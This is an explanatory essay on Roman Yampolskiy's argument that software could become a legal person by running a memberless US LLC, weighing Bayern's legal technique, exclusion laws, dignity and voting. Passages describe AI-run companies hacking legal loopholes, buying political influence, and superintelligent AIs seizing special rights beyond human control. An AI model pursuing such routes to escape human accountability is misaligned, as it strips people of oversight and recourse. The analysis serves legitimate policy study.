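# Roman Yampolskiy's "Human Indignity": AI personhood through company law

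## What does "Human Indignity" argue?

In *Human Indignity* (2018), Roman Yampolskiy argues that software can already become a legal person in the United States if someone puts it in control of a company that no human owns. Nobody would have to change a law or win a court case. He thinks this would demean people, weaken their rights and eventually make their votes worthless.

Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded and directs the Cyber Security Lab. He has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade. He took the legal part of the argument from two law professors, Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki. He mainly adds a discussion of the consequences, many of which also come from LoPucki.

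### Legal persons, companies and rights

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. This includes human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, as well as companies, universities, cities and governments. The law includes companies for a practical reason. A firm with four hundred shareholders could hardly do business if every supplier had to sign a contract with all of them, or if the deeds to its warehouse had to change whenever one of them sold their shares. So the law lets a company own property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. West Virginia's statute on limited liability companies, for example, defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships, government agencies and "any other legal or commercial entity".

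The route to AI personhood in "Human Indignity" doesn't require anyone to believe that a company thinks or feels. Much of the writing on robot rights is about whether a machine could be conscious or deserve moral concern, but this route avoids that question.

Yampolskiy's argument uses a limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of company that is much more flexible than an ordinary corporation. A founder creates one by filing a short certificate with a state. Its owners, called members, typically join by making what the Utah Legislature's *Utah Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2013) calls a "contribution", meaning property or some other benefit. Members can lose what they contribute, but they do not normally owe the company's debts, hence the name.

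An ordinary corporation usually has a board of directors. An LLC gets most of its internal rules from its operating agreement, a private document that sets out how the company works and how its decisions are made. In West Virginia, for instance, the members manage the company unless its founding articles assign that job to managers. An operating agreement can also tie the company's decisions to the output of a program.

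The word "rights" covers three different things in this debate. Private-law capacities are the legal powers to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and an LLC has them from the day it exists. Constitutional protections, such as free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches, limit what a government may do to a person. American courts have extended some of these to companies, one protection at a time. Civil rights, in the sense that matters for Yampolskiy's argument, are a citizen's rights to take part in government, above all by voting, and companies do not vote for presidents or members of Congress.

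A legal system can therefore grant a new kind of person some of these rights and withhold the others. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor sort theories of personhood into "singularist" and "clustered" ones. On a clustered theory, personhood is a bundle of separate entitlements, which is a fair description of how American law has treated companies.

### The argument in four steps

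Yampolskiy does not number his steps, and the paper wanders a little, but the reasoning comes down to this:

1. Existing company law lets software control a legal person. People commonly assume that a new kind of entity needs a statute or a judgment before it can count as a person. Yampolskiy answers with Bayern's technique, in which the founder of an LLC signs an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions and then withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

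2. The software thereby exercises that person's rights. Yampolskiy quotes LoPucki, who says that the company's rights become "effectively rights of the algorithm". LoPucki's list takes in privacy, property, contracts, legal counsel, freedom from unreasonable searches, equal protection of the laws, free speech and perhaps spending on political campaigns. The software could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them. No step of the procedure sets a minimum level of intelligence, so the program might be a few "if" statements or a random number generator.

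3. This demeans people, and the precedent leads to something worse. Some human beings would have fewer rights than trivial software, and if AI became cleverer than people, they would sink to an inferior place in the world. Legislatures that had watched software gain personhood through companies might then grant AI equal rights outright. Software can copy itself almost without limit, so its votes would swamp human ones.

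4. AI-run companies use law and money against people, and legal reform is unlikely to stop them. Such a company would pursue whatever goal someone had written into its algorithm (Yampolskiy calls a goal of this kind a selfish meme). It could look for flaws in laws and contracts as hackers look for flaws in software, which he calls legal-system hacking, and it could convert wealth into political influence. A law that shut AI out of personhood would be desirable, he thinks, but it would mean changing company law in many jurisdictions at once, and he does not expect that to happen. He is no more hopeful about a single standard for company law, and he gives caps on extreme wealth "no chance of passing".

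"Human Indignity" makes three kinds of claim. The claim that an LLC can run without members under a program's direction is about present law, and a court could settle it. The claim that this arrangement insults people is a value judgment. The third claim is a forecast of what legislatures would do next, and Yampolskiy words it as a forecast, writing that the precedent "may catalyze" equal-rights laws.

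The votes in particular depend on that forecast, because controlling an LLC does not confer the right to vote, and LoPucki's list goes no further than campaign spending. The dangers in the fourth step would follow from the companies alone, without any action by a legislature, so a reader who finds the idea of software voters far-fetched still has to address them.

The claim also becomes broader with each author. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, says that autonomous systems may be able to "emulate many of the private-law rights of legal persons", which limits the claim to property, contracts and lawsuits. LoPucki's list adds constitutional protections, and Yampolskiy adds civil rights. Yampolskiy does not examine the company statutes himself, and writes that the details of the legal "hacking" are "beyond the scope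 of this paper".

Yampolskiy recommends a new practice he calls Legal Safety, in which people study attacks on the legal system the way security engineers study attacks on computers. He ends with the bleak consolation that successful legal attacks will probably do less damage than the direct threats from a malevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

### From a 2018 preprint to a 2024 book

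The argument about copying predates the argument about companies. "Human Indignity" cites Yampolskiy's earlier article, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, for its claim about votes. In that article, he called attempts to give machines rights "misguided". He and Joshua Fox expanded it into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), where they point out that artificial minds on ordinary computers can multiply easily and link up far more tightly than people can. They argue that if such minds had human-like rights, a political system meant to help humans get along would break down.

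In that earlier version, the pressure for machine rights comes from sympathy. People readily see human qualities in things, so a robot that looks human might win civil and political rights as one more extension of human equality. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore advise engineers to build intelligent machines as tools that don't look human and can't suffer or want freedom. They oppose rights for machines unless the machines have the characteristics that make humans moral agents, or that make a being's interests count morally. By 2018 Yampolskiy had described a route to machine rights that didn't depend on sympathy, since a program can control an LLC whether or not it looks human.

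Yampolskiy posted "Human Indignity" on the preprint server arXiv on 2 October 2018. Three days later, The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, published a version of it. The American broadcaster PBS republished that article on 7 October. Toronto Metropolitan University's online textbook *Introduction to Law* also reprints it, with the original date.

That article, *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* (2018), is more careful than the preprint. In the preprint, Yampolskiy said that the loopholes might work without anyone having to "persuade any court". In the article, he says that AI systems would gain the rights in question "if that maneuver is upheld in courts". He also describes a different manoeuvre, in which the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member,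 but no human owns either.

Yampolskiy is also more cautious about voting. He still says that votes for self-copying systems would make human votes meaningless, but he calls granting such votes a "significant step" and does not predict that legislatures will take it. He drops the discussion of selfish memes and legal-system hacking, along with the proposals for reform. He says more about inheritance, arguing that a human fortune gets divided among descendants, while a company does not die and can keep accumulating wealth.

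In 2019, the website Mind Matters published an abridgement of the preprint, titled *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You*. It keeps the introduction, the section on indignity and part of the conclusion. It omits the sections on selfish memes, legal-system hacking and human safety, which contain nearly all of the fourth step. The remaining argument is about status and votes, and includes the restored forecast about equal-rights laws.

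The first book version was a chapter called "AI Personhood: Rights and Laws". It appeared in a collection that the media theorist Steven John Thompson edited for the academic publisher IGI Global, *Machine Law, Ethics, and Morality in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Yampolskiy later cited the chapter as a 2021 publication, on pages 1 to 11. The introduction follows the preprint almost word for word, including the line about not having to persuade any court, so it lacks the caution of the Conversation article.

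The abstract of *AI Personhood* adds one sentence, which says that the legal manoeuvre "may be useful to avoid human responsibility or to further automate businesses". The first of those motives was already in the preprint, which quotes LoPucki's list of reasons why someone might launch such a company. Avoiding liability comes last on that list, after terrorism, benefits to chosen people or causes, impact on the world and curiosity. Moving it into the abstract, next to business automation, makes the likely founder seem less like a terrorist and more like an ordinary business trying to limit its liability. IGI Global quoted the new sentence beside its *Interview with Dr. Roman Yampolskiy About The Threat Of Advanced AI*.

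The argument then became chapter 9, "Personhood", of Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), starting on page 158. The book's contents page lists the same six section titles as the preprint from six years earlier, in the same order: "Introduction to AI Personhood", "Selfish Memes", "Human Indignity", "Legal-System Hacking", "Human Safety" and "Conclusions". The text within those sections may have changed.

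The chapter is part of a book with a larger thesis, which Neuroscience News, in *Can AI Be Controlled?*, summarises as a warning that there is no evidence AI can be safely controlled. Chapter 6, "Uncontrollability", takes up more than a quarter of the book's 264 pages and comes right after a short chapter called "Unownability". Yampolskiy connects the two ideas in a separate paper, *Unownability of AI*. He starts from the premise that anyone who claims to own an intangible thing must show control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. But predicting every decision of a more intelligent agent would require being at least as intelligent as that agent, which is a contradiction. He concludes that nobody can control an AI at or above the human level, and so nobody can properly claim to own one.

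In that paper, the point of establishing ownership is to have somebody to hold responsible when an AI causes harm. Yampolskiy adds that legal personhood "would further complicate issues of ownership", and cites his own 2021 chapter for the view that such personhood may already be possible in some jurisdictions. Chapters 5 and 6 concern an AI that has no true owner because no human can control it, while chapter 9 concerns a company that has no owner because of how somebody drew up its papers. In both cases, an injured person would have trouble finding a human to hold to account.

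The two arguments do not fit together perfectly, though. Yampolskiy's case against ownership applies to advanced AI, and he accepts that simple rule-based programs are predictable, whereas the company-law argument applies to any program. An LLC that ran on a few "if" statements would have no human owner, even though anyone who read the program could predict exactly what it would do.

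## Can software control a company that no human owns?

Yampolskiy's first step depends on a reading of American company law that Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out in 2014 and has defended since. The idea of a company without owners is older. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, Reyes (2021) retells a hypothetical from 1986 by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a widget maker called Personless Corporation buys back all its own shares, dismisses its employees and leaves its management to computers. Its legal position barely changes. Dan-Cohen wanted to show how little a corporation resembles a person. Bayern asked whether anyone could actually set up such a company, and concluded that it could be done with an LLC.

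### The vending-machine company

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagines software that runs a network of vending machines. When a machine runs low, the program hires somebody to refill it, checks the work and pays in bitcoin. It can buy new machines in the same way. The example uses bitcoin because a program could hold and send it without a bank account. The network might also undercut its rivals, since with no owner it would not need to make a profit.

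The program could trade like this with no legal form at all, but then an unpaid supplier would have trouble working out whom to sue. An LLC solves that problem. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the procedure in four steps, which for the vending machines would run as follows:

1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the vending software decides, including what to stock, what to charge and whom to hire.
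3. The founder transfers the machines, the computers and any rights in the software to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves. The LLC now has no members, and its operating agreement still ties it to the program.

Nobody disputes the first step or the third, since single-member LLCs are common and any LLC can own machines and copyrights. The second step relies on the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" from *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues. Under this principle, a company's private agreement can treat the output of any physical system as the company's own decision, provided that somebody can prove to a court what the output was. Businesses already do this in a small way when they pay their owners according to a formula that software calculates. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too vague to enforce.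 Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a founder can make the company's agreement as precise as necessary.

A company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default, so the program would have to recognise court papers and hire a lawyer, or the founder would have to put a lawyer on retainer before leaving. The LLC also would not protect a founder who had been personally careless in releasing a dangerous program.

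### The 90-day rule

The dispute is about the fourth step, because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has run out of members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute from the Uniform Law Commission. Under its 2006 version, an LLC dissolves once it has gone 90 days in a row without a member. On that rule alone, the vending-machine company would dissolve about three months after its last member left.

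The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot override, including court-ordered dissolution for fraud, oppression or illegality. Bayern noticed that the 90-day rule is not on the list. He concluded that a founder may lengthen the 90 days or delete the rule, though he acknowledged that the omission might be "an oversight".

It probably wasn't a mistake. The commission revised the act in 2013, and according to its official comment on the dissolution section, everything there is a default rule except dissolution by a court or by state administrators. The revision came out before Bayern's essay, so the drafters were not replying to him, and they may never have thought of software. But they had certainly thought about companies without members, because RULLCA lets someone form an LLC before it has any, so that lawyers can keep ready-made "shelf" companies for later use. A company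 can also end up without members by accident. In one of Bayern's examples, a family LLC loses its last member when the second parent dies, and the children have thirty days to take over.

State laws vary, but several give a founder similar freedom. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that a New York LLC can go without members for 180 days "or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. Nevada's statute, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, also sets 180 days and lets either the founding articles or the operating agreement set another period. Minnesota's 90-day limit applies only after a first member has joined, and the parties can change it. Virginia sets no default limit. The word "period" in the New York and Nevada statutes may imply an end date, so a founder there would be safer setting a limit of a thousand years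 than abolishing the limit.

Vermont has gone further and created a type of LLC that can use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, for some or all of its governance. Bayern sees this as a sign that legislatures are becoming more willing to give software legal authority.

### Why one state would be enough

A founder needs only one state where Bayern is right about the law. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal rules, such as who its members are and who may decide for it. The founder could therefore form the vending-machine company in the most permissive state and put the machines almost anywhere in the country.

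The doctrine covers only the company's internal arrangements. The food, tax and injury laws of the places where the machines stood would still apply, and people could still sue the company. But the doctrine makes reform difficult, because if one state tightened its LLC act, founders might form their companies in another.

### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid the 90-day rule by creating two LLCs, A and B, and starting as the only member of each. Both companies adopt operating agreements that give a program control of their decisions. A then admits B as a member, and B admits A. The founder resigns from both only after this, so neither company is ever without a member and the 90-day period never begins.

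Yampolskiy's Conversation article uses this version, which is harder to attack than the memberless one in his preprint.

Delaware corporate law restricts a similar arrangement. A corporation cannot vote its own shares, even through another company that it controls, because directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes generally have no such rule, and Bayern points out that A and B would not need to vote, since their operating agreements already determine their decisions. However, members can normally amend an LLC's operating agreement, and B is A's only member. Unless the agreements forbade it, the program running each company could rewrite the other company's rules.

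### Would a court allow it?

Scherer (2018), a lawyer who had already attacked the idea in a series of blog posts, made the full case against it in the *Nevada Law Journal*. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* argued that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Scherer read RULLCA as requiring members or managers to run the company. New York's legislators had also used "him or her" for a manager, which he called a "legislative Freudian slip" and took as a sign that they expected human beings to be in charge. More broadly, he argued that judges would refuse to read a statute in a way that produced an absurd result.

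Bayern answers the textual objections well. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute expressly provides for an LLC with no members. Under RULLCA, a member-managed company is one that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers still fits the definition. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades despite the pronouns. Bayern adds that dissolution would not end the company at once, because a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone sells its assets and pays its debts, which can take years.

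To the objection that such a company would be absurd, he responds by asking who would sue and what they would get. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The seller has already been paid, so giving back the house as well would be unfair, and it's hard to say what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered. Courts and commentators once found one-person companies strange too.

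This works better against neighbours than against the state, because an operating agreement cannot waive a state's power to dissolve an LLC. But states usually use that power over unpaid fees and missing reports, which a competent program could avoid. Bayern's comparison with shelf companies is also limited, as he admits, because a shelf company is set up for a future human owner. Scherer's guess about how judges would react to something so unfamiliar could still be right, even if his reading of the definitions is weak.

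A founder who feared such a judge could get nearly the same result with human members who can't intervene. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers, who each take a small fee to join. Any new business decision or change to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 members, and the founder pays 20 to vote no on everything. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the program stays in control. Four friends who liked the project could do this more simply by requiring unanimous consent and promising one another not to interfere. Members can ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, but judges rarely grant the request.

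Bayern calls these obstacles "vetogates", a term from writing on how legislatures block bills. They give the program much more security than it would have if the founder stayed on as sole member, since the founder could normally rewrite the agreement and take the money. A company with 1,000 powerless members technically falls outside Yampolskiy's description because humans own it, but owners who cannot change anything provide little safeguard.

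No court seems to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software, and there is no confirmed example of one. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that no court has recognised an AI system as a person. *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, a September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, still says only that it "might be possible" to set up a corporation run by AI agents. However, founders do not have to publish their operating agreements, so a memberless LLC could exist without outsiders knowing.

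### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

European company law is more likely to require human involvement. According to a 2017 comparison by Bayern and colleagues, German lawyers had been arguing since 1915 about what happens when a GmbH, the German limited company, loses its last member, for instance by inheriting its own shares. The prevailing view is that the company can exist for a transitional period but must then dissolve. One objection to letting it continue is that nobody would be left to make its decisions, and Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could make them. However, only a human can be a director of a GmbH.

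Swiss corporations and limited companies need at least one member and at least one human in charge. A Swiss foundation looks more promising because it never has members, but it still needs a board of human trustees, and the Swiss government expects at least three. A public authority also supervises it permanently.

In Britain, every company must have at least one human director. A limited liability partnership, a hybrid of a company and a partnership, needs two members but no board. Both members can be companies, and they could agree to treat a program's decisions as the partnership's own. If those members were British companies, each would still need a human director, even if those directors never interfered with the program.

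### The laws against AI personhood

Yampolskiy thought legislatures were unlikely to bar AI from personhood, because they would have to change company law in many places at once. Some legislatures have since passed laws against AI personhood without much difficulty by leaving company law unchanged.

Idaho passed the first exclusion law in 2022, by 50 votes to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate. Utah followed in 2024, with votes of 58 to 11 and 19 to 6. AI Frontiers counts four enacted exclusion laws by September 2026, adding North Dakota's from 2023 and Tennessee's, and says that legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. The count of four is generous, because North Dakota's law contains only a general definition of "person". The bill began as a ban that even listed corporations among the things that could not be persons, but Liebman found that legislators removed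 the ban before passing it.

AI was a side issue in the early debates. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had come to her with worries about animal rights, and also mentioned a planned brothel in Texas with robot workers. Utah's sponsor complained about environmentalists using personhood as a weapon.

Idaho's law forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects or what it calls "environmental elements". The law's only other sentence protects the status of any corporation or other business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. Nichols added that sentence after her first draft left companies out.

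This law probably would not apply to a memberless LLC, because the LLC is the legal person and nobody has granted personhood to the program. The cut-off date leaves some doubt. If it refers to types of entity, every Idaho LLC is exempt. If it refers to individual companies that existed in 2022, a newer LLC run by software would have to rely on the argument that a company is not itself an AI. In a 2024 article that Liebman cites, the legal scholar Linda Halsey urged Idaho to repeal the AI part of the law because she saw a conflict between the law and AI-operated companies.

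Utah's law is stricter. Courts, agencies and other public bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, and the law defines personhood to include the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual", such as a company. Someone challenging a memberless LLC could argue that enforcing its operating agreement means recognising a company's rights in a program. The LLC's lawyer would reply that the rights belong to the LLC. Utah's LLC act is a version of RULLCA, so a Utah court might have to reconcile the two statutes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged the personhood law in 2025, but the trial judge dismissed the case as unsuitable for a court to decide.

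AI Frontiers interprets the enacted laws similarly. It says that they do not address whether "corporations can be run by non-persons", and that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin come closer to addressing Bayern's technique. They would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. None of the three had been enacted by September 2026. The property ban would not affect the vending-machine company, because the LLC owns everything, including the program. The ban on holding office is more relevant because it would stop a founder from appointing a program as manager. But in Bayern's design the program holds no office, and its output counts as the company's decision only because the operating agreement makes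 it so. A court might still treat the program as a de facto manager.

A legislature could stop the technique reliably only by requiring every LLC to have a human member with real power to intervene. Making the 90-day rule compulsory would not be enough, because two LLCs that own each other never trigger it. Yampolskiy underestimated how readily legislators would vote against AI personhood, but the laws they passed do not make the change to company law that he thought necessary.

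Argentina's government wants to move in the opposite direction. In May 2026 it submitted a draft company law that would create a category of "non-human corporations". The president's office, Presidencia de la Nación, argues that legal personhood would let such a firm hold its own assets and would centralize its legal relationships. The Next Web (2026) reports that the draft still requires a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply, whereas Bayern's technique leaves no human inside the company.

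Senate committees were debating the bill in June. The minister Federico Sturzenegger said then that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. The bill had still not become law in September, when experts warned that it was a leap into the void, as Pessarini (2026) reported in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*.

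## Would AI personhood reduce people's dignity, rights and votes?

If Bayern is right that a program can run a company no human owns, whether this harms anyone's standing depends first on which rights the company has and whether they belong to the program in any sense that matters.

### The company's rights

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) cites a Supreme Court case for most of the constitutional rights on the list that Yampolskiy quotes. Some of these cases gave companies less than the list suggests. LoPucki cites Hale v. Henkel (1906) for freedom from unreasonable searches, but the Court in that case also denied corporations the protection against self-incrimination that people have. He cites Dow Chemical v. United States (1986) for privacy. The Court accepted that a company could expect privacy inside its buildings, but let the government photograph Dow's plant from the air.

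Yampolskiy wrongly writes that Citizens United v. FEC (2010) permits "unrestricted donations from corporations to politicians". The Supreme Court struck down a ban on independent spending, such as a company paying for its own advertisement about a candidate. Companies still may not give money to candidates for federal office, although some states let them give to candidates for state office. An LLC run by software could therefore buy as many political advertisements as it could afford, which is a considerable power, but it could not donate to a U.S. senator's campaign.

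Bayern claims only private-law capacities for a memberless LLC and treats constitutional rights as a separate question. He has good reason to separate them, because the US Supreme Court has often justified companies' rights by pointing to the people behind them. In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014), it let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse, on religious grounds, to cover certain contraceptives for its staff. The Court reasoned that protecting the company protected its owners, but a memberless LLC has no owners. Such a company would have a stronger argument for free speech, since the Court said in First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978) that the value of speech to the public does not depend on who is speaking.

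The company holds whatever rights there are. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) make a similar point about rivers that have supposedly become legal persons. The legal person in those cases is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, and a legislature could abolish the organisation but not the river. In a memberless LLC, the program is the company's property, and a copy on another computer would own nothing. If somebody deleted the original, the LLC might sue for the loss of an asset.

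LoPucki's phrase "effectively rights of the algorithm" still fairly describes control, because the program would decide how to use every right and no human could overrule it. But the program would not own the company's money, just as a chief executive who controls a company's money does not own it.

### "If" statements, a cockroach and a robot citizen

Yampolskiy's first argument about dignity is that trivial software could have rights that some people lack. He also gives the example of a cockroach, writing that granting it "most if not all human rights" would be "an ultimate assault on human dignity". He says somebody might do this as an art project or to protest the unequal treatment of people.

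Bayern's technique would work with a cockroach. An artist could keep one in a tank and write an operating agreement under which the LLC buys shares when the insect is on the left side and sells them when it is on the right. But the cockroach would not get any human rights. If a visitor killed the cockroach, the LLC might be able to claim the price of another one. The LLC would have some of the rights that people have, such as owning the shares and suing the visitor, but not others, such as the right to marry.

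Some people do have fewer rights than an LLC in certain respects. Yampolskiy mentions countries that restrict speech, religion or the expression of sexuality. In the United States, children and adults under guardianship often cannot make binding contracts, while an LLC run by a random number generator can. However, ordinary companies already have the same advantage over these people. Governments and courts impose the restrictions, so closing Nevada's software-run LLCs would not make people in other countries freer to speak.

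This argument is about an insult, and one occurred in 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Some Saudi women objected that the robot wore no headscarf and seemed to have more rights than they did. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls the announcement a publicity stunt and Sophia essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. But a government made the announcement, so the women were entitled to draw conclusions about whom it chose to honour.

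Sophia's citizenship took nothing away from Saudi women. Yampolskiy asked whether self-driving cars would be allowed on Saudi roads before women, then added a footnote saying that women had been permitted to drive since 24 June 2018. A memberless LLC is an even weaker example of indignity, because no government decides to honour the software. The official who accepts the form and fee probably doesn't know that a program is involved.

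Yampolskiy never defines dignity. For the concept, he cites Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), which argues almost the opposite of what Yampolskiy needs. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was answering critics who feared that technology would create "posthumans", beings with abilities far beyond those of people today, and that this would undermine human dignity. He says dignity can mean either a moral status, in particular the right to a basic level of respect, or a quality of excellence or worthiness that people have to different degrees.

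One being's dignity does not reduce another's in either sense. Bostrom defends the view that human and posthuman dignity are "compatible and complementary". He rejects a "conservation law of moral recognition", under which respect for newcomers must reduce the respect that others receive. He points out that Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, so the total amount of moral recognition can grow. He would extend that status further to anyone who needs it, "flesh or silicon".

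Yampolskiy could reply that Bostrom is talking about beings that deserve respect, and that a program made of a few "if" statements does not. A medal doesn't lose its value when another brave soldier receives one, but it does when the army hands them out to passers-by. Chesterman has a similar worry, which he calls "moral dilution". He argues that the more artificial persons the law creates, the greater the risk that personhood becomes an administrative label with no ethical content.

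Company registrations alone don't seem to reduce people's dignity. Delaware has 2.1 million registered corporations, more than twice its number of human residents, according to *‘The stuff of science fiction’*, a report from the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY. Nobody seems to think less of Delawareans as human beings because of it. Votes are different, because each person's share of the vote shrinks when someone else gets a vote.

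### Would people be demeaned by cleverer machines?

In the second argument, the software is brilliant instead of trivial, and the indignity comes from people losing to it at work and in everything else. This is in tension with the first argument. A legislature could exclude trivial programs made of "if" statements by requiring any program that runs a company to pass an intelligence test, but then the only programs running companies would be the ones that threaten to outdo people.

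Very little of this depends on personhood. Yampolskiy warns that companies led by AI could fire their human workers, but a company with ordinary shareholders can also replace its staff with software, and those workers would lose the same wages. A memberless LLC would differ in having no owner to receive the profits. That might matter a good deal to a tax collector or a trade union, but it is hard to see why it would make dismissal more humiliating.

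Being outperformed also doesn't reduce anyone's dignity in Bostrom's first sense. People already differ enormously in strength and intelligence, and he observes that modern societies hold together because their laws protect people regardless of ability. He makes an exception for a being capable of taking over the planet, which he says might include a superintelligent machine. He argues that anyone who wants to build one should first have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative.

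Yampolskiy worries about that sort of machine. He predicts that dominant AIs would grant themselves special rights and reduce everyone else's, using human "feeblemindedness" as the excuse. AIs that powerful would not need an LLC to do this. Chesterman likewise thinks that superintelligence would put the authority of human law in doubt, whether or not the machines were legal persons. The second argument is a serious one about powerful AI, but refusing AIs personhood would do little to protect people from them.

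### From company to citizen

The third argument, about votes, depends on four conditions. Legislatures would have to treat software-run companies as a reason to give AI equal rights. Those rights would have to include the vote, and every copy of a program would have to count as a separate voter. The copies would also have to vote alike. Yampolskiy doesn't mention this last condition, but it seems likely to hold for copies of a single program.

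Alexander and colleagues give a reason to doubt the first of these. They distinguish between fictional persons, such as companies, and natural persons, such as human beings. The law creates companies and can abolish them, but it only recognises human beings, whose rights rest on facts about what they are. The United Nations calls this recognition "legal identity". It normally starts when a birth is registered, and in most countries it automatically brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues argue that nothing can be both kinds of person. On their account, a memberless LLC is no more a precedent for AI citizens than any other company is.

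Chesterman similarly distinguishes instrumental reasons for personhood, such as making business easier, from inherent ones, which depend on an entity's moral worth. He thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now.

But none of these authors rules out AI with equal rights. Alexander and colleagues expect the pressure for such rights to come from machines that behave like people. Some owners may want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and the law can't easily allow any of that while it classes robots as objects. Chesterman says that if a machine were ever conscious, refusing to recognise it might come to resemble older exclusions based on prejudice. This is close to the route through sympathy that Yampolskiy and Fox described in 2014. If AI does win equal rights, it will more likely be for reasons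 like these than because someone put a simple program in charge of an LLC.

American legislatures have so far moved in the other direction by passing exclusion laws. A September commentary in AI Frontiers opposes those laws but shares Yampolskiy's fear about votes. It warns that a single company could create very large numbers of digital voters, and suggests that banning only AI voting would address the problem better than banning all legal status. It also raises the possibility that voting might teach AI agents human norms of civic duty.

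### How quickly could copies outvote people?

Suppose a country gave the vote to one program and every copy of it, and the number of copies doubled every day. In four weeks, the copies would outnumber an electorate of 160 million, roughly the number of Americans who voted in 2020. There would be 2ⁿ copies after n days, which is about 134 million on day 27 and 268 million on day 28.

The copies would outnumber an electorate ten times the size only three or four days later. They could also decide an election well before they were a majority. If people split 51 to 49 between two candidates, the margin would be 3.2 million votes, and the 4.2 million copies on day 22 could overturn it. Computing power might not be much of an obstacle, because each copy would need to run only long enough to fill in a ballot.

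The speed of doubling matters more. Copies that doubled once a year would need 28 years to outnumber the human electorate, which would give legislators plenty of time to reconsider. If the copies doubled daily, officials would have to register 134 million of them on the last day for them all to vote. A law could prevent this by allowing one vote per developer or by not giving software the vote.

Yampolskiy's company route does not meet this condition. LoPucki notes that forming a legal entity costs as little as $70 in some places. At that price, a program with enough money could set up 160 million LLCs for about $11.2 billion, but none of them could vote for president.

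### The Delaware towns where companies vote

In a few local elections, however, companies do vote. Fenwick Island, a small beach town in Delaware, has let them vote since 2008, when the state legislature amended the town's charter. According to the court ruling in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* (Karsnitz, 2026), any corporation, partnership, trust or LLC that owns property in the town may register for one vote if it was formed in Delaware. An adult American citizen must cast the ballot, with a notarised power of attorney from the company.

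Most of the entities on the Fenwick Island rolls are trusts. According to WHYY, entities cast 109 votes in the town's 2024 election, about a quarter of the total. In 2026 there were 214 entities on the rolls, about 12% of the town's voters, according to Bouthier's report for the local public radio station, *ACLU of Delaware's opening brief in case against Fenwick* (2026). If the proportion was similar in 2024, entities voted at a much higher rate than people did. Spotlight Delaware lists four other towns that let entities vote for mayors or councils: Henlopen Acres, Dagsboro, Bethel and Dewey Beach. Dewey Beach may not belong on the list, since the part of its charter that the court quotes is about people who have put their own property into a trust.

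A property developer has already used companies to cast multiple votes. In June 2018, the city of Newark, Delaware, held a referendum on borrowing $27.6 million for a stormwater pond and other projects. Its charter gave a vote to every company that owned property there, and the developer voted 31 times, according to Shannon's *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* (2019). The council voted unanimously to close the loophole, and the state did so through the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 109* (2019), which the governor signed that July.

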